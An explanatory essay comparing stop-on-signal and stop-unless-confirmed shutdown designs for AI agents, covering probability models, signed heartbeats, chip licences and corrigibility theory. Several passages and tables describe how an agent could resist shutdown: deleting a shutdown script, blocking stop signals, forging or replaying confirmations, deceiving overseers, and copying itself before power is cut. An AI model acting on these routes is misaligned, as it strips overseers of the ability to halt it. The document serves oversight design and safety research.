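# Stop-on-signal and stop-unless-confirmed designs for overseeing AI systems

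## The two designs and the ways each can fail

Stop-on-signal and stop-unless-confirmed are opposite designs for halting a running machine or computer system. A stop-on-signal system runs until it receives a stop signal. An escalator, for example, keeps moving until someone presses an emergency button. A stop-unless-confirmed system halts when nobody gives it permission to continue, or when nobody renews that permission in time. Many trains work this way. The driver must hold down a pedal for as long as the train moves, and if the driver's foot comes off, the power cuts out and the brakes go on.

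The same choice now arises for AI. Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, described both options to Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). A factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, and the AI kill-switch bills now before legislators are based on roughly that idea. For AI, Nitzberg suggested a signal that keeps each data-center chip running. "Every minute, some message must come in", or the system does not operate. Unlike escalators and trains, which cannot tamper with the button or the pedal, an AI system may be able to tamper with its controls, and that possibility changes the comparison between the designs.

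Even with an inert machine, both designs can produce a missed stop, in which the system keeps running when it should have halted, or a false stop, in which it halts when it should have kept running. On February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. He died ten days later. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the marked button beside them. Elevator World, in *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, reports that about twelve people walked by and that the first emergency call came roughly 18 minutes after the fall.

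The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and the neighboring City of Cambridge, in *Escalator Safety* (2026), advises people to note where the buttons are as they approach. WHDH reports in *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) that when the same escalator caught another rider in July, the person ahead hit the button. One rescue cannot show that the campaign helped, but it does show how much a stop-on-signal design depends on someone nearby thinking to press the button.

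Conspicuous buttons can also invite misuse. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority at first kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. With the train pedal, a foot that slips can cause a false stop, and a weight resting on the pedal can prevent a needed one.

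### The parts of a stop

Three of the four places where a stop can fail are the overseer, the oversight channel and the stopping mechanism. The overseer is the person or body entitled to stop the system or let it continue, such as anybody standing near an escalator or the driver of a train. The oversight channel carries the overseer's instruction, for example through a button and its wiring. The stopping mechanism carries out the halt, and may be a brake, a timer, a power switch or a piece of software. In a text on emergency stop devices, the European Commission also distinguishes the control device that gives the stop command from the components that end the hazardous movement. A cut wire and a worn brake may both leave an escalator running, but an engineer would repair them differently and a saboteur would cause them differently.

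The remaining part is the evidence, which is what the overseer can see of the system when deciding. People do not order an emergency stop when they think a warning comes from a familiar nuisance. In 2014, alarms sounded in the control room of a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, as pressure rose. According to Perez, the staff attributed this to a long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes, and the toxic gas that escaped killed four workers.

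Evidence is harder to trust with AI, because much of what the overseer sees may come from the system being overseen. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore lists "an independent basis for judgment" among the requirements for overseeing a running system. Automating the decision does not remove the difficulty, because a kill switch that trips on certain events works only if someone has foreseen and specified those events in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that this is always possible for AI systems that take consequential and irreversible actions.

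### Three forms of stop-unless-confirmed

Confirmation can attach to an action, to a stretch of time or to an alarm.

When a system needs approval before each action, it prepares a step and a person must agree before the step takes effect. The case for this design is strongest when the action can't be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives as examples emails to outsiders, financial transactions, changes to a live database and the release of new code. It argues that reviewing such actions afterwards is not enough when their irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Waiting for approval delays work, and if every held action stops everything, an organization has a reason to demand fewer approvals. The paper therefore proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on the held one and carries on with the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched*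 would let a system that only reads data proceed without stopping for approval. If nobody answers a request for approval, that action doesn't happen, but everything else may keep running.

When permission is renewed at intervals, each confirmation lets the system run for a set time, called the confirmation interval. Nitzberg's chip has an interval of one minute, while the train pedal requires the driver to confirm continuously. A designer may add a grace period, extra time between a missed confirmation and the halt, so that a brief network fault does not shut everything down. Lengthening either the interval or the grace period lets an unwatched system run longer. With an interval of an hour and a grace period of five minutes, a system whose overseer vanishes just after confirming will run for another 65 minutes.

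In the third form, the system runs freely until a monitor notices something odd and raises an alarm. The alarm starts a countdown, and the system halts at the end of it unless someone has investigated and cleared the problem. A bank might let software pay invoices all day but suspend it ten minutes after an unusual payment unless an employee has approved that payment. An old railway rule similarly changed what silence meant after an alarm. Crews on London's Metropolitan Railway protected a stalled train by clipping small explosive charges to the rail behind it. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed with caution, and under the 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, the absence of any further signal counted as a danger signal. The weakness of this form is that if the alarm never sounds, the countdown never starts and the system keeps running.

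Designers can also build both designs into one machine. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2026) requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically and immediately both when it receives a stop signal and when it detects no "validation signal" within a specified time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar pairing for AI systems in which one program, the orchestrator, directs others. An orchestrator that shuts down should signal its subordinates to shut down too, and each subordinate should have a limited lifespan so that it expires if it loses its orchestrator. Combining the designs stops a system in more of the cases where it should stop, but also adds ways for it to stop needlessly.

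### Agents and the messages that govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Perez explains that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent has direct access to tools such as file systems, web browsers and outside services. The language model at its core only produces text. If that text is a request to send an email, a surrounding program with access to the email account sends it. An agent can therefore act on anything its program has permission to access, which may include the systems used to oversee it.

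An AI system may try to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death or bearing anyone ill will. Staying on is useful for almost any goal, because a system that is off makes no progress. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish processing a batch of invoices by midnight, and the agent finds a script on the same computer that will shut it down at eleven. Deleting the script would help it finish the invoices, much as fixing a broken file path would. The goal alone gives the agent a reason to delete the script, though whether it does so depends on its training and instructions.

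Agents can also obey forged stop commands. Perez cites a documented case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, and also deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Interference with the channel comes in two main kinds. Signal-blocking prevents a message from arriving, whether by cutting, jamming, delaying or hiding it. Forgery puts a message into the channel that the overseer never sent. Their effects depend on what the message means:

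| What happens to the message | Stop-on-signal: the message means "stop" | Stop-unless-confirmed: the message means "continue" |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks it | Missed stop: the system runs on | False stop: the system halts although the overseer wanted it to run |
| Someone forges it | False stop: the system halts although the overseer never asked | Missed stop: the system runs on without real permission |
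| It arrives late | The system runs on until the message arrives, and the harm continues meanwhile | False stop, if the interval and any grace period run out first |
| Nobody sends it | The system runs on, which is a missed stop if there was danger | The system halts, which is a false stop if there was no danger |

An agent trying to keep running must therefore block the stop signal in a stop-on-signal design and produce the confirmation in a stop-unless-confirmed design. If an alarm starts a countdown to shutdown, the agent can either block the alarm or forge the clearance.

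The word "forges" in the table is too narrow, because a false confirmation is any permission that should not have counted. An attacker may have made it up or replayed an old one. It may also be a genuine message from an overseer who was deceived by the agent or pressed the button out of habit, in which case it passes every check on where it came from. Deception also works against stop-on-signal, since an overseer who sees nothing wrong sends no stop signal. An agent that controls the evidence can therefore cause a missed stop in either design without tampering with the channel. The designs differ again when the overseer is asleep, dead or cut off. Stop-unless-confirmed then halts the system, as a train stops when its driver lets go of the pedal. Under stop-on-signal the system keeps running, like an escalator with nobody near the button.

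### Two conditions for any halt

Neither design offers much protection if the system can alter the stopping mechanism. An agent could keep running by resetting the clock on a one-minute timer instead of forging a confirmation, or by rewriting the shutdown program instead of blocking the stop signal. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot "alter, disable, or circumvent". *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) similarly treats the ability to halt a process as a property of its surroundings, as with an emergency button or the rods that shut down a nuclear reactor.

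An AI agent's surroundings are mostly conventional software, so whoever runs the program around the model can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, whatever text the model produces. This holds only as long as the agent cannot issue itself a new password or continue running on another computer. The European Union's machinery rules include a version of this condition, forbidding the machine or its operators from changing safety settings in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation.

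Human attackers can also target the mechanism. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. According to Perez, it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. If it had worked as intended, even a perfect channel and an alert overseer might have made no difference.

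The other condition is that halting leads to a safe state. Stopping an escalator generally does. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can let heat and pressure escape and cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. A system that looks safely stopped may also not be. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes on to hold it. The train also depended on air brakes, which were fed by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire in the night, firefighters shut off its fuel, as they would with any burning engine. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

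A halted agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks, instructions it has already sent, and subordinate agents that are still working. This is a bigger problem for stop-unless-confirmed designs, because an overseer who sends a stop signal has some choice about when to send it, while a missed confirmation halts the system whenever the time limit expires. That could be halfway through moving customers' records from one database to another, so the designers must either make the system safe to stop at any moment or build an orderly wind-down into the stopping mechanism.

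## What a simple calculation shows about blocked, forged and lost messages

A stop-unless-confirmed design buys protection against missed stops at the price of more false ones, and a small probability model shows when that is a good bargain. Suppose a system has begun to do something dangerous and ought to halt. Under stop-on-signal, it runs on if the overseer sends no signal, or if the overseer sends one and something blocks it. Let m be the chance that the overseer fails to send the signal, and b the chance that something blocks a signal the overseer has sent. Blocking matters only in the remaining 1 − m of cases, where there is a signal to block, so the chance of a missed stop is

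m + (1 − m)b.

Under stop-unless-confirmed, the system runs on if it receives a false confirmation. Let a be the chance that the overseer confirms out of habit, without looking. Let f be the chance that, when the overseer does not do this, the system gets its confirmation anyway, because someone forged it or tricked the overseer into giving it. The chance of a missed stop is then

a + (1 − a)f.

### An invented example

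The numbers here are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose that under the stop-on-signal design, the overseer misses the danger one time in five (m = 0.2) and the system blocks half of all stop signals (b = 0.5). The chance of a missed stop is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. Suppose that under the stop-unless-confirmed design, the overseer confirms out of habit one time in ten (a = 0.1) and forgery or deception works one time in twenty (f = 0.05). The chance of a missed stop is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, about a quarter as high.

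Under stop-unless-confirmed, a lost confirmation can halt the system when nothing is wrong. An overseer who renews permission every hour sends 720 confirmations in a 30-day month. If the network loses one message in 10,000 and each loss halts the system, the system will have an average of 0.072 false stops a month, or about one every 14 months. For simplicity, we assume that stop-on-signal produces none.

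Which design is better depends on how often a stop is necessary and how much each error costs. If the chance of needing a stop is 0.01 a month, stop-unless-confirmed prevents 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.145) = 0.00455 missed stops a month but causes the 0.072 false ones. Since 0.072 / 0.00455 is about 16, stop-unless-confirmed is better if a missed stop costs more than about 16 times as much as a false stop. If a false stop wastes $10,000 of work, the threshold is a little under $160,000.

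Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Version of the example | Missed stop, stop-on-signal | Missed stop, stop-unless-confirmed | Stop-unless-confirmed is better if one missed stop costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.145 | 16 false stops |
| Nobody tampers or deceives (b = 0, f = 0) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 72 false stops |
| The overseer also forgets one confirmation in 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.145 | 174 false stops |
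| The overseer confirms out of habit 60% of the time (a = 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.62 | No threshold: it is worse on both counts |

Tampering strengthens the case for stop-unless-confirmed by lowering the threshold from 72 to 16. Forgetfulness weakens the case more than an unreliable network does, because a person who forgets one confirmation in a thousand causes ten times as many false stops as the lost messages do.

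If people confirm out of habit, they can remove the reason to use stop-unless-confirmed. Once a passes about 0.58, that design misses more stops than stop-on-signal and still produces false stops. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often people confirm without looking, which researchers have measured in several settings.

The model also gives each design only one chance to halt the system, while a real overseer can send a second stop signal or withhold the next hour's confirmation. If each attempt were independent, stop-unless-confirmed would fail to halt the system three times in a row only 0.3% of the time, compared with 22% for stop-on-signal. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a cut cable also blocks later signals, and an overseer who believed a false report will probably still believe it an hour later.

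### How long a system can run on its last confirmation

After its last confirmation, a system can run for at most the confirmation interval plus the grace period plus the time the stopping mechanism takes to halt it. With an hourly interval and a five-minute grace period, an orderly wind-down of ten minutes raises the maximum from 65 minutes to 75. If danger begins at a random moment and the overseer withholds the next confirmation, the system runs for another 45 minutes on average.

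A stop signal that gets through would stop the system after only the ten-minute wind-down. Stop-unless-confirmed is therefore slower whenever the channel is working, which is a good reason to have both designs, as the European Union requires for remote-controlled machinery. If the two designs failed independently, the probability that a system with both would fail to stop when it should would be 0.60 × 0.145, or about 0.09. The true probability would be higher, because a lie that persuades the overseer to confirm also persuades them not to press the stop button.

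A longer grace period reduces false stops. Suppose the system in the example halts only after two consecutive lost messages. If losses are independent, the chance of two in a row is one in 100 million, and a false stop happens about once every 11,000 years. But the system can now run for two hours on its last confirmation instead of one.

The designer could recover that hour by having the overseer confirm every 30 minutes. This adds almost no burden when a program sends the confirmations. A person would have to send 1,440 a month, and asking more often may well raise a, the chance of confirming out of habit. The model treats a as fixed, so the designer has to account for that possible increase separately.

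Losses also tend to come in clusters, because a broken router or a power cut stops every message until someone repairs it. If the same loss rate of one message in 10,000 came from ten-hour outages, there would be one outage about every 12 years. Each would cause a halt, even if the system tolerated a single lost message. Only a grace period longer than the outage would prevent the halt.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) measures this trade-off for AI agents. In its design, every ten seconds an orchestrator issues a signed message called a heartbeat. Its subordinate agents must attach a recent heartbeat to every request they make to a database or other service, which refuses the request if the heartbeat is too old. An agent without a recent heartbeat may keep producing text, but it can't use these services.

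The longest possible run is the maximum age of a heartbeat, plus the ten-second interval, plus any error in the service's clock, plus any grace period. With a maximum age of 30 seconds and accurate clocks, the limit is 40 seconds, and the longest run in Deochake's tests was 39.2 seconds. A slow clock makes old heartbeats look recent, so when the service's clock ran 30 seconds behind, the longest run rose to 70 seconds.

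Deochake also simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats. With a maximum age of ten seconds, services wrongly refused 1.11% of requests. Raising the maximum age to 30 seconds cut that to 0.15% but doubled the longest run from 20 seconds to 40. These simulations assumed independent losses. In another simulation, agents passed each heartbeat to three randomly chosen peers, which left about 11% of the agents with no route to the orchestrator. The rate of wrongful refusals was 10.8% however few messages the network lost, so a longer maximum age did not help. Passing each heartbeat to five peers connected every agent and reduced the rate to zero.

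Agents can do a lot even if they keep running only briefly. In a test with five working agents, Deochake killed the orchestrator and the agents made 48 more successful tool calls over the next 11.9 seconds, then none. With ordinary access tokens, which last an hour, they made 175 calls in under 45 seconds and could have continued for most of the hour. Whether 48 calls is tolerable depends on what the agents are doing, such as reading files or deleting them.

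### Why blocking is easier than forging

The main argument for stop-unless-confirmed is that cryptography can make a message practically impossible to forge, but no comparable technique can guarantee that a message arrives.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The overseer signs each confirmation with a private key and keeps that key where the system cannot reach it. The stopping mechanism holds the public key, which can check a signature but not make one. The system could therefore read every file on its own machine and still be unable to sign a confirmation.

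However, it could record a genuine confirmation and resend it later. To prevent this, the stopping mechanism must check that each confirmation is fresh. One method uses a nonce, a random number used only once. The mechanism generates the number, the overseer signs it, and the mechanism accepts that signature once. Another puts the time in the signed message, as Deochake's heartbeats do. A nonce requires messages in both directions, and a timestamp requires a clock that the agent cannot change.

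Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, applies this reasoning to AI chips. Small circuits inside the chip would block essential operations unless the circuits had recently received a signed licence. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline. Anyone who steals such a chip can easily block a stop signal, but isolating the chip also prevents it from receiving new licences.

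Each circuit generates a 128-bit nonce for every licence request. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after 36 trillion licences. The licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up with each operation. The allowance doesn't depend on a clock that someone could turn back, and it returns to zero when the chip loses power.

Suppose an agent controls the whole network between itself and the overseer. It can block every stop signal, so b = 1 and a missed stop is certain, however alert the overseer is. If the agent instead needs confirmations to keep running, blocking them all halts it, so it must obtain a valid signature to continue. Deochake's security analysis assumes an attacker with this kind of power, who can intercept, drop, reorder and replay messages but cannot break the cryptography.

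Engineers can make blocking harder by sending the stop signal over several routes and having the system acknowledge it, so that an overseer who receives no acknowledgement knows to go and cut the power. These measures reduce b, and may reduce it a lot in a data center with a guard and a main switch. But the agent may be able to forge the acknowledgement, and all the routes may end at a machine it controls.

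The claim about forgery also holds only for a particular algorithm and key size, and only until someone finds a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's AI models found such an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme that is not yet in use. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The model found the attack in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to break.

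On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had also found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and were irrelevant to the newer US government standards for resisting quantum computers. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

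Both Deochake and Petrie use ECDSA, an older and common signature algorithm. Google's Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certificate authorities that rely on one version of it, according to *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026). Deochake's heartbeats are software, so an operator could switch them to a newer algorithm. Petrie's chips have the public key built permanently into the circuit, so a manufacturer cannot repair them after sale. Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of circuit in each chip, using different algorithms and ideally including some that need no cryptography.

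An attacker who steals the private heartbeat key can sign valid heartbeats and keep the services running. Deochake's remedy is to send every service a new public key over the network, but the attacker may be able to block that message. Stopping the services then depends on a message getting through, as it does in a stop-on-signal design. Petrie would divide the power to sign among several independent parties and use different keys for different batches of chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop for good.

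### Genuine signatures given by mistake

A valid signature shows only that somebody used the private key, and that person may have been careless or misinformed. In the invented example, cryptography that prevented all forgery but no deception would lower f without bringing it to zero. Even if f were zero, the chance of a missed stop would fall only from 0.145 to 0.10, because most of the risk comes from habit.

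Requiring two people to confirm might reduce the number of confirmations given out of habit. If each confirms out of habit one time in ten, independently of the other, both do so one time in a hundred. But if the second person confirms because the first already has, the figure stays close to one in ten. With two people, either can also cause a false stop by being away from their desk.

A program can instead send the confirmations until the overseer tells it to stop. Nobody has to keep clicking, so the formula no longer includes habit, but the overseer must once again notice the danger and act. If the program runs on a separate machine within the overseer's reach, so that nothing can block the order to stop confirming, the chance of a missed stop is m + (1 − m)f, which is 0.24 with the original numbers. That is higher than for an attentive person who confirms every hour (0.145) and much lower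 than for an inattentive one (0.62). With f the same in both cases, the program is the better choice if the overseer is more likely to approve without looking than to miss the danger when nothing prompts a look.

Deochake's heartbeats are automatic in this sense, but the orchestrator that sends them is itself an AI agent. If it misbehaves, it keeps issuing valid heartbeats until somebody notices and shuts it down. Deochake therefore counts the total exposure as the time to detect the problem plus the time for the last heartbeat to expire, and leaves detection to other tools. Petrie also leaves open how a chip's authorizer should decide whether to grant a licence, suggesting only that a national regulator or the parties to an international agreement might make the decision.

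### The dead-switch proposal on LessWrong

*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues for stop-unless-confirmed designs, which it calls dead-switches. It contrasts them with tripwires, which fire only on specific warning signs and so may never fire. With a dead-switch, "You don't have to detect and react to a threat."

The simplest version in the post is a mechanical timer on the power supply of a group of AI chips. If no human operator resets the timer, the power goes off. The timer has no network connection and no signature to forge, so an agent's main way past it is to persuade the operator to reset it. The operator still has to detect a threat, or at least leave the timer alone when something seems wrong. But if the operator is dead, locked out or cut off, the power goes off without anyone having to detect the threat.

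One of the post's examples of a stop-unless-confirmed switch is a tripwire by the post's definition. The switch cuts off users' access to a deteriorating public-facing AI system after enough early indicators have flagged the trouble, so it would fail if the indicators missed the problem.

The post also argues that it should be easy to persuade companies and investors to accept dead-switches, because people who trust their AI system do not expect the switch to fire and can reset it if it fires through carelessness. This is reasonable for a training run that can resume from a saved copy, but less so for a system that halts halfway through a transfer of records. The example above also suggests that false stops would be much more common than real ones.

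One of several commenters who raised objections thought the switch was better than nothing but insufficient, because it leaves the underlying problems unsolved and a superintelligence could easily subvert it. The post concedes the point about superintelligence and recommends the switch for the less capable systems that would come first.

Another commenter worried that a trusted handler could blackmail an AI system by threatening to shut it down unless it did what the handler wanted. Anyone with a stop button could make the same threat, so both designs have this problem. Under stop-unless-confirmed, however, the handler can carry out the threat by doing nothing, which is harder for colleagues to spot. Letting any one of several people renew the permission would weaken the threat, but it would also give the system more people to deceive.

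The most serious objection was that a physical switch works only on hardware that has one, so the developer would have to keep the model from copying itself elsewhere and from persuading people to copy it. The commenter concluded that anyone who could guarantee this had probably solved alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, and would no longer need the switch. That conclusion goes too far, because limits on outgoing data and on who may handle the model's files are ordinary security measures that do not depend on the model's goals. But the developer would still have to prevent copying, and the same is true for stop buttons.

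A reply in the thread pointed out that cutting power to 60% of the chips would immediately make a large model less capable, and asked how it would copy itself then. The model might make the copy before the power is cut, depending on how long the switch waits for a reset. In one of the post's examples, the switch fires if nobody resets it within a week, which could give a model most of a week at full power to copy itself.

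## What an agent gains by interfering with each design

In the probability model, blocking and forgery have fixed probabilities, but an agent that chooses its actions will try whichever kind of interference serves its aims. Decision theorists usually model such an agent as assigning each possible outcome a score, called its utility, and taking the action with the highest average score. In this sense, an agent "wants" to keep running if the outcomes in which it runs score higher, whatever is going on inside it.

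### Paying to control a stop button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it would gain nothing by taking control of them.

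Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, used a three-step model to show how delicate that indifference is. The agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for its ordinary task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will sacrifice part of its task to make a press less likely if the reward is too low, or more likely if the reward is too high.

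Suppose, for example, that the task is worth 10 points, the reward for shutting down is c, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button. The agent expects 5 + 0.5c points if it leaves them alone. If it tampers, the task is worth only 9 points. Distracting the programmers cuts the chance of a press to 10%, so the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75. Alarming them raises the chance to 90%, which is better if c is above 10.25. Between those values, the agent expects more points from leaving them alone. The range narrows as tampering takes fewer points off the task, and if it takes none, only a reward of exactly 10 removes the incentive to tamper.

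Setting the reward too high may be the more dangerous mistake. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the stop button working, and a broken button can lead to a missed stop. If a confirmation channel failed from neglect, the agent would halt, so indifference seems safer in a stop-unless-confirmed design, although Soares and colleagues consider only a button.

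Thornley (2024) proved more general results in *The shutdown problem*. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and these options differ only in how likely a press is. According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause one.

The proof assumes six things about the agent:

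- Its preference between two prospects stays the same whatever other options it has.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- It does not care how probability is divided among outcomes that it ranks equally.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It has no objection to tampering with the button as such, and cares only about what results.

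This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts and prefers to discover more of them. It might discover zero to five facts in a short run before shutdown, and zero to five in a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or call them exactly equal, and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six of those pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

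The third theorem concerns how much the agent will give up to prevent a press. Suppose the agent is patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. If a press is coming before that step, it will give up the same 50 facts to prevent the press, because it can get the 101 facts only if it keeps running. A more patient agent will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

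Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of having solved this problem by training the agent to dislike tampering. An agent trained not to block access to a button might still hide behavior that people would object to, use misleading arguments to dissuade them from pressing the button, make threats or build a decoy button. It might also really dislike tampering but still do it when the gain is large enough.

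Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting off the street than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down gives an agent new evidence that carrying on may be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between obeying the request and defying it, which violates Thornley's last condition. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but argues that such lapses are very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

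The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much an agent will care about what its overseers want. Thorstad's argument also depends on the overseer making a request. In a stop-unless-confirmed design, the overseer may say nothing, and silence is much weaker evidence than a request.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent an incentive to seek human oversight. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U but the robot doesn't, and the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to the human and wait for an answer.

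Acting yields E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields E[max(U, 0)], the average after replacing every negative value with zero. This is never less than E[U] or 0, so the robot never loses by waiting. It gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

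Despite the game's name, waiting in it is much like asking for approval before each action. The main difference is that the human in the game always answers, so the game doesn't show what a robot should do when no answer comes.

The result weakens when the human makes mistakes or the robot is confident. Suppose that an action is worth either +10 or −10, and that the human gives the wrong answer either never or one time in ten:

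| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, human never wrong | Value of waiting, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these equal stakes, a robot that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot is. If the human errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 60% confident should wait, but one that is 95% confident does better by disabling the switch and acting. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never errs.

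Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people are more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how quickly the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait for the human when it is uncertain about the action's value and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. It has more reason to go ahead or switch itself off without asking when it has a strong expectation about the action's value and the human often overrules its best guess. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

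The formula also covers an overseer who approves everything out of habit. Their answers do not depend on U, so π′ is zero, and they never overrule a robot that expects its action to be good. The gain from asking is then zero, so any drawback to asking, such as a delay, would give the robot a reason to go ahead without permission.

Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. Soares and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent may find that drugs do, and then resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it was never uncertain about whether satisfaction was the right goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit. In their model, the human is the robot's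 only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

### Agents that know things their overseers do not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* but kept a rational human and an AI with identical interests. They found that the AI should sometimes act without asking.

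In their example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows only whether the code for the job is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

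If the AI always asks, the person learns nothing from the question. The average value is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. This policy is worth 1 point on average. The pair does better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, which is worth 1.75. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0 when asked, but older code now runs on version 1.0 too.

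If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is one of its best policies. But if it can share only part of what it has observed, more communication can make it ask less often. Garber and colleagues proved that in some games, letting the AI send just one more kind of message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Giving the human more information can also lead the AI to ask less often.

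They also studied a human who infers nothing from the AI's decision to ask. More information can make such a human's decisions worse, so even an AI with the same interests could have an incentive to keep the human less informed. This matters for anyone who must decide whether to confirm based on the system's own reports. A short status report conveys only part of what the system knows, and these results do not guarantee that a somewhat longer one would make an agent more willing to ask.

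### Reversing the default

Most of these papers model a stop button, so readers must largely infer what happens when silence halts the agent. Thornley's first theorem seems to apply directly, because it depends only on how each option changes the chance of shutdown. The trigger can therefore be the absence of a valid confirmation instead of a button press. An agent that prefers to keep running will then choose whatever makes a missing confirmation less likely.

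Suppose that running for another hour is worth 100 points to an agent, and that it faces a 1% chance of being halted. Under stop-on-signal, the agent would gain one point on average by blocking the signal. Under stop-unless-confirmed, it would lose 99 points on average by cutting the channel, but would gain one point by guaranteeing its confirmation. The incentive to interfere is therefore the same size under both designs, but the target is different. If false stops make a halt more likely, the incentive is larger.

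What an agent gains by interfering depends on its aims as well as on the design:

| What the agent's aims favor | Stop-on-signal | Stop-unless-confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing | Block the stop signal, or hide whatever would prompt one | Forge a confirmation, or persuade or deceive the overseer into giving one |
| Stopping | Forge a stop signal, or alarm the overseer into sending one | Block the confirmations |
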